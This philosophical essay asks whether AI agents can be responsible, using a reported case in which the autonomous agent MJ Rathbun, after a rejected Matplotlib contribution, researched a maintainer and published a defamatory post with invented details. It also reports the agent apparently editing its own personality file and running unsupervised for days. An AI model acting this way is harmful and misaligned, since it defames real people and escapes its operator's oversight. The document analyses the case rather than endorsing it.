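# Whether AI agents can be responsible members of society: intention, self-awareness and the conditions of responsibility

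## What it means to hold an AI agent responsible

To hold someone responsible for an act is to treat the act as their own, in a way that makes praise, blame or punishment appropriate. People who do this usually assume that the person had some aim, knew roughly what they were doing and could have responded to a good reason not to do it. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model run in a loop with tools and memory. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the conditions for holding someone responsible are and whether such a system could meet them. A dispute over a small piece of software in February 2026 raised most of these difficulties.

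### The Matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from one of them, Scott Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and from the posts that followed it. He writes that the project was facing a surge of poor code produced with AI tools, so the maintainers began requiring a human in the loop for any new code who can show that they understand the change.

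An AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun sent the project a contribution. It answered a request labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which software projects use to mark small jobs suited to newcomers. *First Open Source Contribution*, a post on the agent's blog (Rathbun, 2026), describes the work. The job was to replace one function for joining arrays of numbers with faster ones. The agent first did this mechanically, in 52 places across 20 files, and the project's automatic checks failed because the replacements could not join arrays of different dimensions in the same way. It then sorted the uses into three cases and reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed.

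Shambaugh closed the request because the maintainers had meant the task for human beginners, and he regarded this as routine. The agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent attributed the refusal to insecurity and fear of competition, accused him of prejudice and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the affair, including that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. The agent later apologised on its blog and in the discussion thread, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

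Nobody knew at first who was running the agent. Shambaugh later used the account's public activity record to show that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. His post is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator then wrote to him anonymously. According to the statement, which the database also reproduces, the project was a kind of social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, and then mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the complaints came in, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

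No one has verified this statement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a human was posing as one. The speed of the research and the style of the prose support the first possibility, as does the apology, which does not fit a prank. The operator's anonymity and the lack of any logs beyond the public ones count against it. Willison was also unsure, because an agent of this type might well do such a thing on its own, but its owner could also easily prompt it to. If the operator ordered the post, this is a familiar case of a person using a tool to defame somebody. The questions are harder if the agent acted without instruction or approval, which Shambaugh thinks is more likely.

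### How an AI agent differs from a chatbot

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a text. In a chatbot, a person types a message, the model produces a reply, and nothing more happens until the person types again. An agent program gives the same kind of model a text containing instructions, notes from earlier work and a list of commands the model may issue. When the model's output contains a command, the program carries it out, for example by running code or posting a comment, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it, and a timer can start it again with no person present.

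Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer. At the operator's instruction, it had set itself timed reminders to check for mentions of its name, look for projects, submit code and answer comments. Since the model carries nothing over from one session to the next, OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in text files, which the agent rereads at the start of each session and can edit. One of these files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The standard version, as The Decoder quotes it, includes the lines "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone". Rathbun's version called it a "scientific programming God" and contained the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and a rule against being an "asshole". The operator did not know when some of these lines had entered the file, so the agent may have written them itself. The operator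 also switched between models from several companies. Only a set of files and accounts, and the software that used them, stayed the same under the name MJ Rathbun.

In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot in its reach. A bioethicist writing about the case in Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* points out that agents can now make phone calls, file work orders and create cryptocurrency wallets, while earlier systems answered customers' questions or processed data. If a chatbot had produced the same 1,100 words, it would have shown them to one user, who would have had to decide whether to publish them.

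### Senses of "responsible"

In the simplest sense, a thing is responsible for whatever it causes. The agent was causally responsible for the post, but so were the operator and the companies that trained the models, and Shambaugh's refusal was also a cause. Causing something is therefore not enough to deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It may be wrong to blame that person even though they caused the explosion.

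People also speak of responsibilities that come with a role, as when a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions what a lawyer owes to a client. Shambaugh had a responsibility of this sort to review contributions. Rathbun had something similar, since its operator had assigned it a job, but a guard dog has a job too, and having one does not make something blameworthy for doing it badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also describes responsibility as a virtue, as in "a very responsible child". This use can mislead when people discuss responsible members of society, because an AI agent might behave reliably and considerately for years without being something that anyone could properly blame if it stopped.

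Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost or penalty for a harm. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as an employer who must pay for damage that an employee caused. Shambaugh holds that in theory whoever deployed an agent is responsible for what it does, but in practice he could not find out whose computer the agent was running on. The Truthdig essay raises the worry that legal personhood for agents would let humans hide their own faults.

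Moral responsibility, the sense that matters most here, concerns whether a person is related to their act in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate. It is distinct from liability, and either can exist without the other.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

There may be more than one kind of moral responsibility. In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in reply to Susan Wolf, who had argued that merely tracing bad acts to a person's "real self" is superficial. Watson answered that an act that comes from someone's values can show what they care about and how they rank it, which is morally important. He called this attributability. But he agreed with Wolf that blame usually involves more, because people also make demands on one another and treat people worse for failing to meet them. This is accountability, and because it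 exposes someone to adverse treatment, it raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. If someone's upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for a standard, that may be a reason to hold them less strictly accountable, even though the act shows quite accurately what they are like.

David Shoemaker later added answerability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns the judgements about what was worth doing that led them to act, and accountability concerns their regard for others. Calling someone answerable means that it makes sense to ask them why they did this rather than something else.

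In the Matplotlib case these are quite easy to separate. The attack fits the agent's soul document well, and someone could say that it showed what Rathbun was like. It is less clear whether the document expressed the agent's values or only the operator's taste in characters, partly because the file had mixed authorship. The agent also gave lengthy reasons for both the attack and the apology. An answer to "why did you do that?" is useful only if it reports what actually led to the act, and Rathbun's later statements give reason to doubt that its answers did. In one comment it attributed its instructions both to its operator and to itself.

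Accountability looks like the hardest kind of responsibility to apply to an AI agent. In the same comment, the agent argued that an employer can correct or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. This is a weak defence of the operator, because the operator could have switched the machine off. But the comment points to a real difficulty in sanctioning the agent, which Shambaugh describes as ephemeral, editable and endlessly copyable. The Truthdig essay goes further and claims that an agent can produce words of regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, apologise or repair the damage.

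Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Attributionists, among them T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, hold that anyone who meets the conditions for attributability is open to blame, even if they could not have recognised that what they did was wrong. If they are right, the main question about Rathbun is whether the post expressed the agent's own judgements. Their critics, including Shoemaker, would still ask whether the agent could understand the demand it had violated.

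### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept two conditions for moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats as jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom, which hypnosis, for instance, removes. The knowledge condition requires that they were suitably aware of what they were doing. In the entry's example of the second condition, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, we would want to know whether he was aware of what he was doing (he may have taken the button for a light switch), what made it wrong, what might follow from it, and that he could have done something else.

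The name "knowledge condition" is slightly too strong. A poisoner who buys arsenic from a notorious liar, and happens to get real arsenic, does not strictly know what he is putting in the tea, but he is just as much to blame. Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, many would blame him for what happened to Mary's arm even though he didn't know what the button did.

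Rathbun's operator is in a position similar to John's. The operator did not know about the attack, according to the statement, but had arranged not to know by telling the agent to reply without asking. Michael Zimmerman defends a strict view, on which this ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier choice that the operator knew was wrong. On a looser view, it is enough that the operator could and should have foreseen trouble from an unsupervised agent told never to back down. The looser view seems more plausible here, because under the strict view people could avoid blame by not thinking about what their agents might do.

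The agent wrote about what it was doing, why it was justified, what effect it hoped for and, in the apology, why it had been wrong. These statements would be good evidence of all four kinds of awareness if a human had written them, but they are much weaker evidence from a language model because it has learned from a great many human quarrels and apologies.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be answerable for it. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count. Healthy adults are both. An infant is only a patient, because people can wrong a baby but nobody sensibly blames one for crying. A company may be an agent but not a patient. People condemn companies for fraud or pollution, and courts fine them, yet few think that a company feels anything. People disagree about whether companies are moral agents in their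 own right or whether blaming a company is only a way of blaming the people in it.

Readers of Shambaugh's post mixed the two ideas. One commenter said that Rathbun was a conscious mind with feelings, and that it had taken responsibility for an outburst by apologising. The first claim would make Rathbun a moral patient and the second a moral agent, but neither claim by itself implies the other. An AI agent might be only a moral patient, like the infant, only a moral agent, like the company, or neither.

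### The argument in six premises

The usual case against holding AI agents responsible draws on several requirements at once. Set out separately, they are that a responsible agent must have:

1. beliefs and goals;
2. aims that are its own, and not merely ones that it has been set to pursue;
3. intentions, so that it does some things for the sake of an aim and does not merely bring them about;
4. awareness of itself;
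5. control over its acts that is guided by reasons, so that a good enough reason against an act could have stopped it;
6. fitness for blame and sanction.

If all six premises are true, an AI agent that lacks even one of these features is not responsible for what it does. An agent that has all six might still not be responsible, because the list may omit other requirements. Someone who thinks AI agents can be responsible can answer each premise either by denying that responsibility requires the feature or by arguing that some AI agents have it.

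Philosophers have disputed whether each premise is a requirement for responsibility. The first is perhaps the safest, but it requires very little if, as Daniel Dennett proposed, a thing has beliefs and goals whenever treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. The second has to allow for people who got nearly all their aims from their parents or their church. The case of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food counts against the third, because many would blame her even though she intended no harm. The fourth goes beyond the knowledge condition, which requires awareness of the act but not of oneself. Hardly anyone rejects the fifth outright, though philosophers disagree widely about how sensitive to reasons a person has to be.

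The sixth depends on what blame is for. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the question of who is responsible is only the question of whom reward or punishment would usefully influence. By that standard, an agent that behaved better after a reprimand would be a candidate for responsibility, whatever went on inside it. R. Jay Wallace objects that such theories leave out the attitude that blame involves toward the wrongdoer for what they have already done.

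The premises are no more settled as descriptions of AI agents, as the Rathbun record illustrates. The agent revised its code when the checks failed, which looks like responsiveness to reasons. It then attacked the person who rejected the code, in keeping with an instruction in a text file not to back down, and apologised within the same 59 hours. Someone who thinks AI agents have aims and intentions can cite each of these steps, and so can someone who thinks the model was continuing a story about a combative programmer.

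## Intentional systems in Dennett's sense

The first of the six premises requires a responsible agent to have beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for much of his career that this requirement is easier to meet than people tend to suppose. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess computer.

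The word "intentional" is a little misleading here because it comes from "intentionality", the philosophers' term for aboutness. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Dennett capitalised the word in 1971 to distinguish it from the narrower idea of doing something intentionally. Calling a program an intentional system therefore does not yet mean claiming that it acts with intent in the legal sense.

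### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

One way to predict a thing's behaviour is to find out what it is made of and what is acting on it, and then apply the laws of nature. Dennett calls this the physical stance. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The physical stance should always work in principle, but it often requires more measurement and calculation than anyone can manage.

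Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This saves much work, but the prediction fails if the clock is broken.

The intentional stance adds the assumption that the thing is rational. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explains how to apply the stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. His rule of thumb is to credit it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. We then work out what it ought to want in the same way, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know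 which way it will go without studying its brain or its training.

When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people usually revise their view of what the agent knew or wanted before they question whether it is rational. If predictions keep failing, the revisions become more cumbersome, and people eventually fall back on the design stance.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a coding agent

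In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. From the physical stance, we could calculate when the switch will close from the properties of the metals and the air temperature. From the design stance, we only need to read the dial, because the boiler is meant to come on when the room is colder than the setting. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it to be warmer, and so predict that it will turn on the boiler. This prediction is right, but we could already make it from the design stance, and talk of wanting invites misplaced questions, such as whether the thermostat might change its mind.

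The intentional stance is much more useful with a chess program. Dennett calls tracing the electrical signals through the computer "a pointless and herculean labor", and by 1971 the best programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the instructions by hand. A human opponent can instead predict the program's move by asking what the best move would be. In a typical position perhaps half a dozen legal moves have any merit, so this narrows the options a lot even when it does not single out one.

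But the prediction can go wrong in more ways. The opponent may misjudge what information the program has, fail to find the best move, or assume the program is well designed when it has a flaw. Today's chess programs play far better than any human, so a human opponent often cannot predict the program's next move but can predict with near certainty that it will win.

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, is harder to predict from any stance. The physical stance is impractical because it would mean tracking the states of processors in data centres. The design stance works well for the ordinary software around the language model. Anyone who has read that software can predict, for example, when the agent will reread its memory files. The design stance works much less well for the model itself, because nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine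 its output. A training process set them, and knowing what the training rewarded gives only rough predictions.

From the intentional stance, the agent wanted its code accepted and had the information that the automatic checks had failed, so we would expect it to look for the cause and revise the code. It did, and a programmer who knew nothing about language models could have predicted this.

The attack on Shambaugh fits less well. An agent that only wanted its code accepted would have looked for another task after a routine refusal. Someone who knew that its personality file contained an instruction not to back down might have predicted an argument, though perhaps not a post about Shambaugh's character. Adding a desire for revenge makes the attack look rational, but if people can only supply that desire after the event, the explanation is no evidence that the stance predicts anything.

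### Dennett's criterion and the charge that it admits too much

In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the chess computer really had beliefs. He wrote that one could call them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" and the predictions would be the same. Ten years later he tightened the criterion, requiring behaviour to be reliably and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance, and made the bolder claim that anything meeting it was a believer in the fullest sense. In *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009) he wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, regardless of what it is made of or how it works inside. He had already made this point in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) with the phrase "whatever its innards".

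According to Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. This seems to include a great many objects. Dennett himself applied the strategy to clams, to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning. An electrician he knew said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked.

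Dennett also raised the objection to his own view, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and picked the belief and desire to fit. Explaining Rathbun's attack as revenge has the same fault unless it also lets us predict what the agent does next.

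This answer excludes the lectern, but it less clearly excludes the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a "unity condition" that would exclude the thermostat too. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. A purely physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that these movements share and other movements lack, but they are united by the animal's desire for food. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so it has no varied behaviour for a desire to unite. A coding agent seems to meet Bennett's condition, because it edits files, runs checks and posts comments, and these actions have little in common except that they all help to get the code accepted.

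Dennett treats belief as a matter of degree. He concedes that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, because the same device connected to other equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines gradually giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear for complaints, some facts about geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its internal states could do, until it becomes practically impossible to interpret them as being about anything except heat and this particular room. At that point Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat. So although the criterion is stated only in terms of behaviour, a system needs a rather complex internal structure to satisfy it in any interesting way.

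### Why the ascription is not mere fiction

Dennett contrasted two views of belief. On one view, asking whether somebody has a particular belief is like asking whether they have a virus, and on the other it is like asking whether they have style. He thought both were partly right, because a belief is an objective fact about someone but can be seen only by taking the intentional stance.

Dennett defends this against an objection he borrowed from Robert Nozick, about Martians who know so much physics that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. The Martians have no need of the intentional stance, so it might seem that humans have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that Martians who tracked only the particles would miss what physically different actions have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General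 Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers as he dials. But he and many other people could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes the idea of a pattern more exact by using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. It shows six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, which one program produced by printing five black bars and then adding different amounts of noise. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots may take fewer. Ten bits can identify any of the 900 dots, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits for the exceptions plus a short description of the bars. The list of exceptions gets longer as the noise increases, and for the noisiest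 picture this method saves no bits.

Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than dot by dot, whether or not anyone has found it. "It is trying to get the checks to pass" is efficient in this sense because it covers a long series of commands in a few words, with a few exceptions. People with different interests may tolerate different exceptions and so prefer different descriptions, but how well each description fits the data is a matter of fact.

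Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points rather than extra pieces of matter. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to describe real forces. Dennett contrasts them with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, a point he can define but no science would have any use for.

Critics have found it hard to tell how realist this view is. Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), suggests a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be able to interpret it that way. This would rule out interpretations that succeed only because the interpreter built in a long list of special cases.

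### List's realist version

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as what constitutes it. He thinks many people will find it too generous to say that whatever an interpreter can usefully predict as an agent is "by definition" an agent. He compares the stance's success to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not what their ability to drive consists in. Physicists similarly take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

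The relevant agency is belief-desire agency, the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or rankings of such states. Some object that an AI system is only running an algorithm, but the same thing can be correctly described at more than one level. List points out that a human being is also a physical system in which neurons fire, and it is still true that people go to work in order to be paid.

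Dennett and List will agree about most systems, but they can disagree when a system behaves just like an agent and there is independent reason to doubt that it is one.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block described such a system in 1981. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length and store them in a machine. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up replies.

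Nobody could build Block's machine. With only ten sensible ways to continue at each word, there would be 10²⁰⁰ conversations of 200 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, so its size doesn't refute him, but it does make his example a weaker guide to real machines. A machine of any feasible size has to produce its replies by some method more compact than storing every conversation. A language model cannot have stored 10²⁰⁰ conversations, although it can reproduce passages it has memorised.

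A defender of Dennett's criterion probably has to accept that the imaginary machine is an intentional system and say that the good sense in its replies came from the programmers. List's version handles the case more easily, because the conversation would be evidence of agency and the discovery of the table would be stronger evidence against it. But this means that evidence about what happens inside a system can overturn a verdict based on how it behaves.

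### Searle on real and as-if intentionality

John Searle's objection applies to real machines as well as imaginary ones. He held that saying a computer has beliefs is like saying a dry lawn is thirsty, which no one means literally. In his view, the computer behaves as if it had intentional states, while humans and some animals really have them. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, quote his view that "mental states are biological phenomena", which he classed with growth and digestion.

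Dennett could answer that the lawn is like the lectern and unlike the chess computer, since supposing that the lawn is thirsty doesn't help anyone predict more than they could from its being dry. He also distinguished having information from merely storing it. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses its information only in a weak sense, whereas the chess computer uses its information to select a move. Strasser and Wilby reply to Searle that there may be other ways to achieve agency than the way living things do.

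None of this would do much to persuade Searle, because he can grant that the predictions succeed and deny that their success bears on whether the thoughts are real. The disagreement is partly about whether anything remains to be explained once the behaviour and its internal causes are known. It matters for responsibility because, if Searle is right, present AI agents do not satisfy the first premise, and better performance alone would not change that.

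### Do language models have beliefs?

A common argument that language models do not have beliefs is that their training adjusts them to predict text, and nothing in that process mentions truth or belief. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2025), whom List quotes with approval, think this argument is too hasty. Evolution did not directly select for true beliefs either, but an accurate representation of the world is very useful for many tasks, including predicting text. A model trained only to predict text might therefore develop internal states that function as beliefs. They conclude that whether this has happened is "largely an empirical matter".

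List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the prompt varied, and that individual neurons encoded coordinates. These findings make it hard to argue that the models only track which words go together. They are weaker evidence that the models have beliefs, because a belief also has to guide what the believer does, and a model could encode where a city is without using that information to plan a trip.

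As opposing evidence, List notes that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to different wordings of the same question. If a person did this about a simple matter of fact, people would doubt that they had a settled view. Dennett thought that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there is sometimes no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, and the same might be true of a model on some topics.

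An agent's actions, as well as its answers, are evidence of what it believes. Suppose a coding agent is asked whether a function can handle arrays of different dimensions, and its answer depends on how the question is worded. If its edits nevertheless always avoid using the function on such arrays, ascribing to it the belief that the function cannot handle them predicts most of what the agent does, and the inconsistent answers are noise in the pattern. If the edits vary with the wording too, there is little reason to ascribe the belief.

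In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues explained the shifting answers differently. On their view, a chatbot plays a character, and the model behind it can play many others. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

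This view dates from when most people knew language models as chatbots, and it is compatible with Dennett's. To predict what a model playing a combative programmer will write, people have to ask what such a programmer would believe and want, so they are taking the intentional stance towards the character. Dennett made a related point about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who claimed to predict the behaviour of animals in boxes without mentioning beliefs or desires. According to Dennett, the predictions worked because the animal had only one sensible thing to do in the box. If a mouse had learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and somebody moved the bar an inch further away, Skinner's laws would imply that the mouse would jab at empty air, while everyone else would expect it to take another step. Someone who says that Rathbun was "only continuing a story" may likewise be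 relying on the character's beliefs and desires to know how the story continues.

The idea of a character makes it less obvious which thing has the beliefs, especially since Rathbun did not always run on the same model. List answers a similar question by attributing agency to the whole system that the computer implements, not to the computer. For Rathbun, that system would be the model together with its files, instructions and tools. List's answer would gain support if predictions based on the personality file kept working after a change of model. If they stopped working, the model would look more important.

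List concludes that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. Strasser and Wilby are more cautious, because they think the intentional stance works for an artificial system only within the domain it was designed for. This is plainly true of a chess program. The restriction is harder to apply to an agent that does as many different things as Rathbun did. Such an agent has limits too, but nobody knows in advance where they are, and the stance may fail on unfamiliar tasks even if it works on familiar ones.

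On the whole, the case for calling current coding agents intentional systems in Dennett's sense is strong, since people who work with these agents predict much of what the agents do from their instructions and information. It is less certain whether the agents have beliefs in List's sense, which depends more on what researchers find inside the models.

### Intentional systems and moral agents

Dennett did not think that being an intentional system made a machine responsible. He wrote in 1971 that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of whether the computers are conscious or belong to "the community of moral agents". He thought it much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be morally responsible. He considered the choice of stance practical. A person could take the intentional stance when playing against the computer,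 the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, without being inconsistent or inhumane.

Strasser and Wilby observe that other writers take anything capable of acting intentionally to be potentially responsible for what it does, and therefore a moral agent. Strasser and Wilby see this as a reason to be wary of taking the intentional stance toward present systems, since it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of an important task. But they acknowledge that Dennett avoids the problem by reserving a separate "personal stance" for treating something as an ethical being. He looked for much more before taking that stance, including beliefs about beliefs. A maintainer who expects an agent like Rathbun to answer a refusal with an attack has a good reason to block its account, but would need a further reason to resent the agent.

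## Agents with purposes: when goals matter to the agent

The second premise requires a responsible agent to have aims of its own. A chess program tries to win in the sense that people can predict its moves by assuming that it does, but most people think winning doesn't matter to the program. Rosenbloom (2023), a computer scientist who spent decades designing general models of the mind, tried to build this intuition into a definition in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*.

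### Rosenbloom's definitions

Rosenbloom defines a goal broadly as "something desired", which can include reaching a certain state, keeping to a norm or maximising a score. He defines an agent as a being with a mind directed at goals, where a mind is a set of functions and doesn't imply consciousness. A purpose is more than a goal because it "truly matters". An intent is a purpose of a self-aware agent, which for Rosenbloom means roughly one that understands itself through a model of itself. An intentional agent is an agent that has intents.

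Rosenbloom adds in a footnote that Dennett's intentional systems are closer to his own category of mere agents. The chess program, for example, is an intentional system in Dennett's sense but at most an agent in Rosenbloom's. Someone who plays in a tournament because they need the prize money for rent is an intentional agent, since winning matters to them and they know that they are the one who needs the money. An animal struggling out of a trap may have a purpose but no intent if it has no understanding of itself.

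On these definitions, it does not matter where an aim came from. The tournament player may have got their love of chess from a parent, but it is still their own if they care about it.

Rosenbloom thinks that any agent, even one without purposes, may have responsibilities, because a responsibility is an obligation to a goal. But he thinks they become "more compelling" when things truly matter to the agent, and still more so when the agent is intentional. An AI agent without purposes could therefore have duties in a thin sense, like a night watchman who does not care about the building.

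The argument then depends on what "truly matters" means. Rosenbloom connects it with visceral feelings such as pain and pleasure, which evolved to create an urgency that is very hard to ignore. In his earlier work on Sigma, a computer model of the mind, he had made emotions change how the system thought, rather than only giving it facts about emotions to reason with. He judged that this still fell short of feeling. He suspects that the difference lies in the physiology of living things, probably in their chemistry, but admits that a general definition of "truly matters" remains unclear. Philosophers have suggested several ways to define it.

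### Staying alive

Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that things matter to a being because it has to keep itself in existence. An organism, unlike a stone, survives only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. Food is therefore good for it and poison bad, whatever anyone else thinks. Jonas accused early theorists of self-regulating machines of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo that homes in on a ship serves a purpose, but the purpose belongs to the people who fired it.

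The enactive school in philosophy and cognitive science developed this idea. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require an agent to maintain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of its own activity, and to regulate that activity by norms that arise from its need to keep itself going. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three requirements, because the sugar feeds the processes that rebuild the cell, including the parts it swims with. Their definition is not restricted to living things, so a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself might also qualify.

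Goals do not seem to matter to current AI agents. The files that make up a language model stay on a disk whether or not the agent succeeds. MJ Rathbun's reminders and memory files helped keep it active, but its operator supplied the computer and decided when to switch it off.

One difficulty for this account is that people often care about things that do nothing for their survival, and a hunger striker puts a cause ahead of it. Some enactivists answer that habits and ways of life also sustain themselves through activity. A violinist's playing, for example, maintains the skills and friendships that keep her playing. This answer makes the account more plausible for people, but makes it harder to explain why a software agent with persistent habits could not have goals that matter to it.

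### Giving a damn

In a 1979 essay about understanding language, John Haugeland argued that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". He thought people can follow a story about shame or loyalty partly because they have something at stake in their own lives, including what sort of person they are.

In later work Haugeland explained caring as commitment to a standard. If a chess player sees her opponent move a rook diagonally, she objects, because she insists that the game be chess. A scientist who gets a result that her theory rules out has to find the mistake or, in the end, give up the theory. Caring in this sense is already close to responsibility, because it means holding oneself to getting something right. A chess program also rejects a diagonal rook move, but it would enforce any other rule a programmer gave it in the same way.

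A language-model agent is a harder case than those Haugeland had in mind. It objects to bad arguments, checks its own work and admits mistakes. But if someone rewrites its instructions, it may defend the opposite standard just as strongly. People also change their commitments under pressure, though they usually lose something by doing so, and Haugeland gives no measure of how firm a commitment has to be. Asking the agent whether it cares would not settle the matter, because it learned to answer such questions from people who do care.

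### Pleasure and pain

The account closest to Rosenbloom's hints is that an aim matters to a being only if the being feels good or bad about the outcome. This requires phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. The account explains the urgency he describes and why nobody worries about a thermostat's goals.

However, people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but do not mind it, so a sensation alone is not enough to make something matter to someone. An outcome can also matter to someone who will feel nothing when it happens. A parent, for example, may care deeply that her children do well after her death. A defender of the account can reply that she feels something about it now. The more serious problem in applying the account to AI agents is that researchers have no agreed test for felt experience in a machine.

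### Adapting when the world changes

Functional accounts avoid this problem by considering only what a system does and what it would do in other circumstances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) take this approach in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They count a robot that finds its way across a room as acting towards a goal even if it has no beliefs like a person's. Two older definitions they compare differ on whose goal it must be. Franklin and Graesser (1997) wrote that an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) wrote that agents act to meet "their design objectives".

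*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more exactly, as systems that would adapt how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

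Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of getting the cheese are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

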